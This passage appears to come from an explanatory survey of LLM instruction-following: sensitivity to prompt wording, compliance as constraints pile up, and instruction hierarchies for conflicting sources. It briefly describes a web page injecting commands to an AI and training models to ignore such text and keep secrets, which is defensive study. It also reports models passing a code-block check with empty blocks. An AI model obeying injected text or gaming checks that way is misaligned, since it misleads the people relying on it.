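| Qwen3 4B | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models and raised their average scores. The 8-billion-parameter model was already steady, and neither of its changes was statistically reliable. But the difference between its two trained versions was reliable, so the choice of training instruction had some effect. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but uncertain difference, and Mistral 7B showed none.

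Lower sensitivity to wording may not mean better command-following, because a model that has learned to do one task regardless of the prompt will also be insensitive to wording. All ten test phrasings asked for the same judgement with the same two labels, so they could not show whether the trained models would still follow a different request. The losses described in the previous section are a reason to test this.

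In a second test, on product searches, the result depended on the scoring method. When Qwen3 8B wrote out its label, the standard deviation rose after training from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7, depending on the training instruction. When software compared the probabilities of the two labels, the standard deviation either fell from 1.4 points to 1.2 or stayed at 1.4. The model wrote a valid label about 99.8% of the time, so the formatting problem that Hua and colleagues found cannot explain the disagreement between the methods. All the changes are half a point or less, and neither method gives strong evidence of an effect.

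### Training on many phrasings

The most direct way to make a model robust is to train it on several phrasings of each task, as FLAN's developers did with ten templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared ways of doing this on four Llama and Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 48 datasets, tested them on 11 datasets with other types of task, and scored the answers by their overlap with a reference.

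When trained on one phrasing per dataset, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 47.9, but only 21.0 with the worst test phrasings. Training on several phrasings raised its worst score to 36.3, and raised Qwen3 0.6B's from 30.8 to 44.9. The larger models gained less, and some methods of training on several phrasings lowered the worst score for Llama 3.1 8B. With every method, the gap between the best and worst phrasings remained at 40% to 57% of performance. Most of the test tasks had short, fixed answers, so the gap may be different for longer responses.

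The order of the training examples also matters, because training updates a model on one batch of examples at a time. The gains above came from using only one phrasing in each batch. Putting every phrasing of the same example into one batch worked less well. One explanation, from Sadrieh's thesis, is that the phrasings' gradients conflict. A gradient indicates in which direction and how strongly to change each parameter. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two phrasings had gradients with opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The conflict was greatest in the model's first layers, perhaps because these depend most on the exact text of the prompt.

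Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES method removes some of this conflict. It drops the smallest 20% of each phrasing's gradients. For each parameter, it then finds whether the positive or negative gradients have the greater total, and averages only the gradients with that sign. Suppose four phrasings give changes of +3, +2, +1 and −2 for one parameter, and the first step drops none of them. The ordinary average is +1, but Prompt-TIES ignores the −2 and averages the other three to get +2.

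In the two smallest models, this roughly halved the variance between phrasings on individual examples that the model could solve with at least one phrasing. It also gave Qwen3 0.6B the best average score but made Llama 3.2 1B somewhat less accurate. It had no clear advantage in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. More consistent answers were not always correct. On one reasoning question that Sadrieh checked by hand, the model gave the same wrong answer with every phrasing.

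The thesis and the later paper differ on the best simple schedule. The thesis recommends shuffling all phrasings and examples together, while the paper finds that using one phrasing per batch most reliably improves the worst results. Both advise against putting all phrasings of an example into the same batch. The other two schedules are easy for a developer to try.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

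Another approach adds a penalty to the loss when a model responds differently to two phrasings. In a method called PPCL, the loss is

L = L_original + L_paraphrase + λ · JS(p, q)

The first two terms are the ordinary SFT losses for the two phrasings. The distributions p and q contain the model's average token probabilities under each phrasing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their midpoint m:

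JS(p, q) = ½ · Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ · Σ q · log(q/m)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 under one phrasing and 0.5 under the other, and "no" otherwise, the divergence is about 0.10.

A related method, CoIN, works on the model's internal states instead, making them more similar for different phrasings of one example and less similar for different examples.

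In Sadrieh and Štefánik's tests, neither PPCL nor CoIN reliably beat plain training on several phrasings. PPCL made Llama's answers more consistent on familiar kinds of task, but not on new ones. CoIN separated different examples very well when the text included the correct answer, as it does in training, but it had almost no advantage with the prompt alone, which is all a deployed model receives. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3 8B, for which CoIN gave the best average score. The researchers did not tune every setting of the two methods for each model, so better settings might narrow the gap.

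### Training on damaged instructions

Real users also leave out words and make typing errors. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, combined three instruction datasets with 122,806 examples and altered varying shares of the instructions, from none to all. They removed small words such as "the" and "of", or shuffled, deleted, replaced, inserted or misspelt about a quarter of the words.

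The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Training | Intact test instructions | All test instructions damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.7 | 54.9 |
| Intact instructions | 66.8 | 50.6 |
| Half damaged | 67.0 | 54.8 |
| All damaged | 66.6 | 53.8 |

Tuning on clean instructions made this model more fragile than its base version, and mixing in damaged instructions reversed the loss without lowering the score on intact prompts. The benefit was not general, since Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU scores hardly depended on the mixture and Llama 3.1 8B's scores on the damaged reasoning tasks differed by at most half a point. Damaged training data may therefore be worth adding when users write carelessly, but it does not by itself make a model robust.

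### Whether users still need to find the right phrasing

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer commercial models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They changed the prompts without changing the right answer, and recorded how far accuracy fell with the most harmful change in each category. The figures are percentage points, averaged over the six sets:

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
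|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, missing or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference to three of these models. The exception, GPT-5, ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues expect its usual performance to be better. However, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have produced cleaner questions than people would.

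Damaged words were a bigger problem, and it is unclear whether reasoning helps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from three kinds of word damage only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite effect for GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these studies. With thinking on, its accuracy fell by 14.7 points when prompts contained simulated keyboard errors, the largest drop of any leading model tested. Its accuracy on clean prompts was nearly the same with and without thinking. The samples had only 100 questions, but a reasoning mode does not remove the need to correct a prompt.

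For ordinary requests, users of models like these probably don't need to search for a special phrasing. One clear sentence should work about as well as another on average, and a phrasing that improves the result for one input may worsen it for another. Users' time is better spent correcting typing errors and stating missing requirements. Exact constraints still need more care, since even GPT-5 sometimes passed with one wording and failed with another, and the layout of a prompt can matter more when it contains many rules.

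The shop can settle on one instruction and test it on a sample of real complaints, but it cannot control how customers write, so the sample should include misspelt and oddly worded messages. If the shop is choosing between models, it should also try several phrasings with each, because in Romanou and colleagues' tests a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

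## How many instructions a model can follow at once

A company that wants more control over an assistant usually adds rules to its prompt, and each added rule is another way for a response to fail. A model that follows nearly every rule when given one at a time may follow all of them together in only a minority of responses. How many rules it can handle depends as much on what they require as on the model.

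### The arithmetic of many constraints

Suppose that a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, and that breaking one does not change its chance of breaking another. It then meets all of them with probability

P = p^k

Here p corresponds to instruction-level accuracy and P to prompt-level accuracy. These are some values of P:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | 10 constraints | 20 constraints | 80 constraints |
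|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 67% |

If a model follows each constraint independently with probability p, then p must be at least 0.9^(1/20), or about 0.995, for 90% of responses to meet all 20 constraints. That is about one failure in 200. With 80 constraints, the failure rate can be no higher than about one in 760.

The formula is only useful for prediction if p stays the same when the prompt gets longer. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this with a benchmark called ManyIFEval. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gave each one with between one and ten compatible constraints, so that only the number of constraints changed. The table applies the formula to their average scores for ten constraints, using either the rate for a single constraint or the rate when all ten were in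 the prompt:

| Model | Met alone | Met among ten | All ten, predicted from "alone" | All ten, predicted from "among ten" | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 66% | 25% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

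Multiplying the rates at which a model follows each constraint gives a good estimate of how often it follows all of them, but only if those rates are measured with all the constraints in the prompt. Harada and colleagues did this calculation with a separate rate for each type of constraint. Their estimates were off by an average of 2 percentage points when they measured the rates among ten constraints, and 34 points when they measured each constraint alone. A developer who tests each rule separately will therefore greatly overestimate how often a response follows all of them.

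Scores on easier tests are a poor guide to how well a model follows many instructions at once. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B all scored between 84% and 87% on IFEval, whose prompts have at most three constraints. On prompts with ten constraints, reasoning before answering helped. DeepSeek-R1, which checked the constraints one by one in its reasoning, met all ten in 38% of prompts, twice as often as DeepSeek-V3.

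### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) is the most detailed study of this decline. Its benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint, all checked by code, and 4,527 prompts with one to twelve constraints each. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters. Software discarded combinations that were impossible to satisfy, including about 98% of those with twelve constraints.

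Vasileva tested 15 models and recorded the smallest number of constraints at which each one fully succeeded on fewer than half of the prompts:

| Model | Falls below 50% at | Average constraint met, one in prompt | Average constraint met, eight in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 78.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 90.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 80.3% | 50.2% |
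| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 3 | 77.6% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 | 80.8% | 12.1% |

Of the other eight models, seven fell below 50% at two constraints, and Kimi K2.6 was below it with just one.

Some of these thresholds are probably too low, because most models could produce only 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 had a limit of 16,384, which alone moved it from tenth place to second. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five. Refusals also lowered the results of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, accounting for about half of their failures on solvable prompts.

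Averaged over all models, each added constraint reduced the share of constraints met to 92.2% of its previous value:

average share met = 72.0% · 0.922^(k − 1)

Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 points. The share of fully successful prompts also follows a smooth curve, falling by a little under a third with each added constraint, although the paper calls this collapse a "phase transition", which suggests a sudden break.

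Constraints on structure and order lost about twice as much of their initial rate per added constraint as constraints on particular words or letters. These are examples, averaged over the 15 models:

| Constraint | Met when alone | Met on average, one to twelve in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
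| Put the sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs, each with a minimum number of sentences | 100% | 40% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

A model only has to include a required word once, but it has to track an exact count or an ordering rule until the last sentence. Vasileva supports this explanation with a partial score for near misses, which gives 0.96 to a 48-word response when 50 words were requested. For the rule never to repeat a word, the average partial score was 78.6%, although only 28.4% of responses complied. Compliance also tended to decline fastest for the constraints with the largest gaps between these two measures (a correlation of 0.58). The models mostly interpreted such rules correctly but broke them at some point in the response.

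When given many instructions at once, some models also met constraints only superficially. In 82.4% of the responses that passed the rule requiring code blocks, the blocks were empty.

### Why the average predicts too few successes

With eight constraints in the prompt, the models met 41% of constraints on average. If the chance of meeting each constraint were independent of the others, they would have met all eight in 0.41^8 of prompts, or less than 0.1%, but they did so in 5.7%.

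Most of the difference comes from averaging before multiplying. If one model meets each constraint 80% of the time and another 2%, their average is 41%. But the better model meets all eight constraints in 17% of its prompts, so the two together succeed in more than 8%. GPT-5.5 met each constraint close to 80% of the time at this load. Applying the formula to each of the 15 models separately and then averaging gives about 1.5%.

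Prompts, like models, differ in their success rates. Some combine easy constraints, such as a forbidden word and a ban on digits. Others include an exact character count, which the models met only 4.5% of the time when the prompt had eight or more constraints, so these prompts had almost no chance of full success. Most of the successes therefore come from the easy prompts.

Some failures occur together. A refusal or a truncated answer can fail many constraints at once, and a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. For most pairs of constraints, though, Vasileva found almost no correlation between failures (0.067 on average). This is evidence against the idea that the models fail mainly because particular constraints interfere with each other.

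Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, give more weight to such interference. They define a soft conflict as two instructions that are hard, but not impossible, to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To score a prompt, they gave Llama 3.3 70B each pair of its instructions, counted how often the model broke at least one of the two, and divided the total for all pairs by the number of instructions. The average score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two instructions to 2.03 for prompts with ten.

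This rise is weak evidence of growing conflict. Ten instructions form 45 pairs, and the score per pair hardly changes with the number of instructions. If a model followed each of two unrelated instructions 88% of the time, it would break at least one in 23% of responses (1 − 0.88²), which roughly matches a score of 0.24. The score may still help find prompts that are hard to follow, but it does not distinguish conflict from ordinary difficulty.

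### Planning, correction and retries

Vasileva tested three ways of helping the models, each on three of them. Telling a model to plan before writing made no consistent difference, and GPT-5.5's threshold fell from eight constraints to seven. The comparison prompt in this test allowed equally long output, so additional output length could not explain the result.

Having the model check and revise its own response raised full compliance by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. It helped most where the model had made the most mistakes.

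The most effective method was to generate five responses and count a success if any of them met every constraint. If a single response succeeds with probability P and the attempts are independent, at least one of N succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − P)^N

With P = 1/3, five independent attempts would produce at least one success 87% of the time, a gain of 53 points over a single attempt. The largest gains Vasileva measured were only 22 to 24 points, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again, even though its five texts were almost always different. Across these experiments, correction and retries raised the threshold by one or two constraints.

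Retries also help little unless something can pick out the good response. Elder and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B ten instructions, and it initially followed 66% of them. They then had it rewrite its response five times and kept the best version. The share of instructions followed rose to 70% when the same model chose the best version and to 75% when code did. The model correctly judged whether a response followed an instruction only 73% of the time. Rewriting a draft worked better than generating five new responses, but telling the model which instructions it had broken slightly reduced the benefit.

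### From ten rules to five hundred

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested much longer lists. Each prompt asked for a short essay and contained between 10 and 160 rules. Five of them were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule:

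| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 80 rules, about four of 800 essays followed every rule, and with 120 or 160 rules, none did. By the power law, Claude Sonnet 5's results correspond to following each rule 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% with 40. The added rules were simple rules about single words, so harder types of rule cannot explain this decline. But every required word had to fit into the same short essay, which gets harder as the list grows.

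Eliav also tested every list of rules in Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), plain text, prose and a table, placing it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. No format was best for all models. The share of rules followed usually differed by about two percentage points or less between Markdown and plain text, although Qwen 35B did 4.8 points better with plain text at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a more serious problem with prose and tables. At 40 rules, the share it followed was 18.1 points lower with prose than with plain text, often because it returned a fragment of its own checking instead of an essay.

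Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer can easily test both positions. However, neither position nor format made a list of 80 rules reliable.

Models score much higher when researchers count each instruction followed than when they count only responses that follow every instruction. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include up to 500 given words. When given all 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them.

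According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of listed words, then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined at a steady rate, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early. Models left out words near the end of the list more often than those at the start, especially when the list had 150 to 200 words. In the longest lists, the omissions were spread evenly.

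These scores are already out of date. About a year after the original test, the software company Arize ran a new version, IFScale-2026, on newer models. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports a roughly tenfold improvement.

Such progress is compatible with Eliav's result because a model can follow a very high share of instructions and still produce few perfect responses. A model that included each of 500 words 99% of the time would include all of them in fewer than 1% of reports. To include all of them in half its reports, it would need to include each word 99.86% of the time. The share of instructions followed is still the better measure when partial success is useful, as in a report that should mention as many topics as possible.

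### Measuring load with meaningless rules

Kutomanov objects that the number of rules is a poor measure of load in all of these tests. The rules differ in difficulty, and because they apply to the same text, each one can make the others harder to meet. For example, in StyleMBPP, Harada and colleagues' second benchmark, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met a limit of 79 characters per line in Python programs 97% of the time when it was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. The result does not show how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from the harder combined task.

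Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a stream of unrelated words and a list of replacement rules such as "lake -> stone". Each rule applies to a different word, and following one never affects what another requires. A program can check each replacement against the only correct answer.

Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini on 2,958 prompts that required 642,430 word replacements in total, and accuracy fell as the number of rules grew. This is good evidence that the number of rules matters by itself, at least for this older model, because the rules could not compete for space or contradict one another. Kutomanov defines a model's instruction capacity as the largest number of rules at which it still makes a given share of replacements correctly. For a share of 95%, GPT-4o mini's capacity was about 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

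GPT-4o mini can still make mistakes when given 38 rules, its measured capacity. If each rule applied only once and the failures were independent, a 95% success rate would give a perfect text in about 14% of cases. The measure also leaves out most of what makes real instructions difficult. An instruction such as "escalate the complaint if the customer seems distressed" requires the model to decide whether the rule applies and how to follow it, whereas "replace lake with stone" needs no judgement.

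### What happens with real specifications

For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined the system prompts of 50 working agents with realistic user requests to make 707 prompts. Agents are systems that can call software tools to complete a task. Forty of the agents came from public code collections and ten from companies. The prompts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

QwQ-32B had the highest rate of full compliance, at 27.2%, followed by OpenAI's o1-mini at 26.9%. o1-mini met 59.8% of individual constraints and GPT-4o met 58.5%, compared with GPT-4o's 87.0% on IFEval. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better, but the types of failure are still informative.

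Conditional constraints, such as one that applies only when the output exceeds 100 words, were the hardest, and the models met between 24% and 42% of those that applied. To find the cause, Qi and colleagues took failed cases from four models and removed the condition, so that the constraint always applied. The model then complied in more than 30% of these cases, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition held. Constraints on tool use were also difficult, and most errors came from using a forbidden tool or omitting a required one. By contrast, o1-mini met 80.8% of constraints given through examples.

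No model completely followed more than a tiny share of prompts longer than 6,000 words. Long prompts usually contain more constraints and more complicated ones, so length may not be the cause. The power law also predicts AgentIF's results badly if it uses the averages. With 12 constraints, each followed 59.8% of the time, it predicts full success on about 0.2% of prompts, but the actual figure was 27%. The prompts vary widely in how many constraints they contain, and constraints whose conditions were not triggered did not count.

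AgentIF confirms that the problem is not limited to odd rules about letters and sentence lengths, but it gives no reason to expect the same thresholds in practice. Vasileva calibrated each constraint in the tests above to be moderately difficult even on its own, and calls the benchmark a stress test. That difficulty explains why GPT-5.5 failed most prompts with seven of those constraints, while the much older o3-mini met all ten ManyIFEval constraints in 78% of prompts.

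Ordinary writing rules vary in difficulty as well. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports how often seven models met more realistic constraints. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met each of four constraints at least 99% of the time: avoiding contradictions, leaving out given keywords, having a clear purpose and reporting features correctly. But it avoided unsupported superlatives in only 74.6% of responses and hit a target range for reading ease in 60.2%. If failures were independent, 44% of responses would meet all six constraints, and the last two would account for almost all of the failures. Rewording or dropping one hard rule can therefore help more than removing several easy ones.

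### Reducing the load

The easiest remedy is to remove unnecessary rules. If a model follows each rule in a 20-rule prompt 98% of the time, it would follow all of them 67% of the time. Cutting the prompt to 12 rules would raise full compliance to 78%, even if the model followed each remaining rule no more reliably than before. Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt at about 40 rules instead of polishing its wording. That figure comes from tests of five models on one kind of essay, and newer models may handle more rules, so a company should find its own limit by testing the complete prompt. Harada and colleagues needed only about 500 test responses, spread over one to ten constraints, to predict a model's full compliance well.

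Splitting a task can help when its parts need different rules. If the shop's assistant has to classify a complaint, decide on a refund and write a reply, the instruction to write in a friendly tone is irrelevant to the classification. With three prompts, each can include only the rules for its own step. But the model still has to follow every rule, so splitting improves compliance only if it follows each rule more reliably when it has fewer to handle. GPT-4o met all ten constraints in 21% of ManyIFEval's prompts and all five in 57%. Two separate steps with five constraints each would both succeed in about 32% of cases. For o3-mini with high reasoning effort, the same calculation gives 81%, compared with 78% for a single prompt, which might not justify a second request. Qi and colleagues and Eliav both recommend splitting, but neither tested it. A later step may also break a rule that an earlier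 one followed.

Code can handle some rules instead of the model. The shop's software can insert the order number, a fixed closing sentence and the date in a certain format, so the prompt does not need instructions for them. For rules that the model has to follow itself, such as a word limit, a program can check the response and request a rewrite.

A judging model is a poor substitute for code when code can check the constraints. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o check responses with ten constraints, it approved 66% of them, although only 21% met every constraint. The shop should also decide which rules a reply must never break and check those separately, because a full-compliance score counts a missing safety warning and an extra comma equally.

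## Which instruction is followed when several conflict

An assistant usually receives text from several sources, whose instructions may conflict. For example, a shop's system prompt may tell its assistant to answer only in English, while a customer asks for a reply in French. A web page the assistant opens to look up a delivery date may also contain an instruction for AI systems to write in capital letters. Developers train models to rank such sources, but getting models to learn the ranking has been hard. In a detailed test of models from 2024, every model followed the company's instruction over the user's less than half the time on average.

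### Why ordinary tuning leaves the question open

The SFT loss has no term for who made a request. The chat template marks the source of each message, but if the training examples rarely contain a system prompt that contradicts the user, a model can reach a low loss without learning which source to follow when they conflict. Checkable rewards don't depend on the source either, because a program that tests for French gives the same reward whether the system prompt or the user asked for it.

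Ordinary instruction tuning may do harm when a web page contains commands. It trains the model to follow commands, and a command on a web page looks much like one from a customer. The tendency to obey embedded commands is therefore partly a side effect of the training that teaches the model to follow plain requests.

### The order that OpenAI trains for

OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. In that previous version, OpenAI (2025) lists these levels, from highest to lowest:

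| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which nobody can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or its own messages to the model |
| Developer | The company that builds a product on the model |
| User | The person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec that companies and users can override, even by implication |
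| No authority | Web pages and other tool outputs, attached files, quoted text, the model's earlier messages |

OpenAI reserves the "system" level for itself, so the shop's system prompt counts as a developer instruction here. Guidelines are easy to override. For instance, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

To apply the ranking, the model should first collect every instruction that might be relevant. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-ranked instruction, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like mistakes, and follow the rest. The ranking therefore applies to individual instructions, not whole messages. If the customer asks for two sentences in French, the assistant should write two sentences in English.

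*IH-Challenge* (2026), which describes a training dataset for such rankings, puts the idea in terms of sets. Each source's instructions define a set of acceptable responses, and the procedure starts with the highest-ranked source and keeps track of which responses remain possible. For single instructions, one way to write this is as follows, where F is the set of responses still allowed and A is the set that the next instruction accepts:

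- if F and A overlap, the new F is F ∩ A
- if they do not overlap, F stays the same

The shop's rule allows only English responses. The request for French conflicts with that rule, so it is ignored, but the request for two sentences is compatible with it and is followed. The web page's command to write in capitals is compatible with both, so it would also be followed if the page simply ranked last. The Model Spec prevents this by giving the page no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some.

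The new version also covers what a model has learned about a user from earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The shop's assistant should therefore still reply in English even if it remembers that the customer usually writes in French.

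The Model Spec is a statement of aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the spec. Anthropic makes a similar admission about *Claude's Constitution*, its description of how its models should behave.

### Building the training pairs

The first study to train models for such a ranking was *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues in 2024. They trained models to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted, including requests to do the opposite or to do an unrelated task. This is how *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) summarises their method, and later datasets use the same contrast. Training examples for the shop might look like this:

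| Shop's rule | Customer's request | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only in English | Delivery date, in two sentences | Two sentences in English |
| Answer only in English | Delivery date, in two sentences, in French | Two sentences in English |
| Answer only in French | Delivery date, in two sentences, in English | Two sentences in French |
| Answer only in English | The meaning of "bouilloire" on the box | An explanation in English that it means "kettle" |

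A model trained on only the second example could learn to ignore everything customers say about format. The first trains it to keep following compatible requests. The third swaps the two languages, so the model cannot succeed by always choosing English. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* also creates another example from each conflict by swapping the roles. The fourth looks like a conflict because it contains a French word, but the customer hasn't asked for anything the shop forbids.

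For DPO, each example also needs a rejected response, which for the second could be a fluent answer in French.

*HIPO* (2026) uses 2,000 pairs of system and user prompts from an existing collection, 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. In one conflicting pair, the system prompt forbids direct answers and requires the model to respond with questions, but the user asks for a plain fact. In an aligned pair, the user asks for advice on electric vehicles, and the system prompt only requires the response to offer options and explain their context.

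The simplest conflicts are between instructions from two sources. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, which can conflict in ten pairings. About 10,000 SFT examples first teach the model to recognise the markers that separate the levels. About 8,700 preference examples then teach it which level takes priority. A further 1,000 examples each contain at least three conflicts.

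*IH-Challenge* uses reinforcement learning with tasks that a program can grade. A higher-ranked instruction may require JSON output, ban emoji or any mention of competitors, or tell the model to keep a PIN secret, while a lower-ranked message conflicts with it, deliberately or by accident. It generates new difficult examples during training, so the model cannot rely on memorising a fixed set.

OpenAI measures how well its models follow the Model Spec by having GPT-5 Thinking grade their responses against written rubrics. Staff test each rubric on sample responses that people have already labelled as compliant or not, and review any disagreement by hand.

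### How often the system prompt won

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, a study presented at the AAAI conference, tested six models from 2024 on conflicts that a program can judge. They took 100 ordinary writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible constraints:

- English or French
- all capitals or all lowercase
- at least 300 words or fewer than 50
- at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5
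- including or avoiding two keywords
- using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than two

One constraint went into the system prompt, and the other into the user's message along with the task. Each constraint appeared once in each position, which gave 100 × 6 × 2 = 1,200 prompts. The researchers also tried repeating the task in the system prompt, and adding an instruction there to always follow the constraint. They then tested longer, more realistic versions of all the prompts.

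The table shows how often a response satisfied a constraint that stood alone, and how often it satisfied only the system prompt's constraint when there was a conflict. The first three columns of figures are for the short prompts, and the last averages the conflict results over all three layouts and both prompt lengths:

| Model | No conflict | Conflict | Conflict, with added emphasis | Average under conflict |
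|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 40.8% |

The models could follow these constraints but usually did not give the system prompt priority. Emphasis helped every model with the short prompts, but even GPT-4o still failed more than a third of the time. Larger models were not reliably better.

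Some failures satisfied neither constraint, for example by giving an answer in both languages. To set these aside, Geng and colleagues calculated

priority adherence = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of responses that satisfied only the system prompt's constraint and R₂ the share that satisfied only the user's. A model that ignored the source of an instruction would score about 50%. GPT-4o mini scored 47.5%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.6% and Qwen 7B 14.4%. Claude and Qwen therefore tended to favour the user, perhaps partly because the user's constraint came in the same message as the task.

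The content of a constraint also mattered. All six models were more likely to use lowercase than capitals, to write more sentences rather than fewer, and to leave keywords out rather than include them. The two GPT models were best at following the system prompt over the user on language and letter case, while Qwen always followed the user on language. A shop's English-only rule could therefore have produced very different results on different models.

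Models seldom pointed out the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 12.0% of responses. Of those, 47.9% followed only the system prompt's constraint, 0.7% followed only the user's, and 51.4% followed neither. Llama 70B mentioned the conflict more often, in 20.3% of responses, but then followed the user (37.7%) more often than the system prompt (30.7%). Geng and colleagues attribute the GPT models' pattern to the training that Wallace and colleagues described. If so, that training taught the models not to side with the user after noticing a conflict, but did not teach them to notice most conflicts.

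### Other signs of authority

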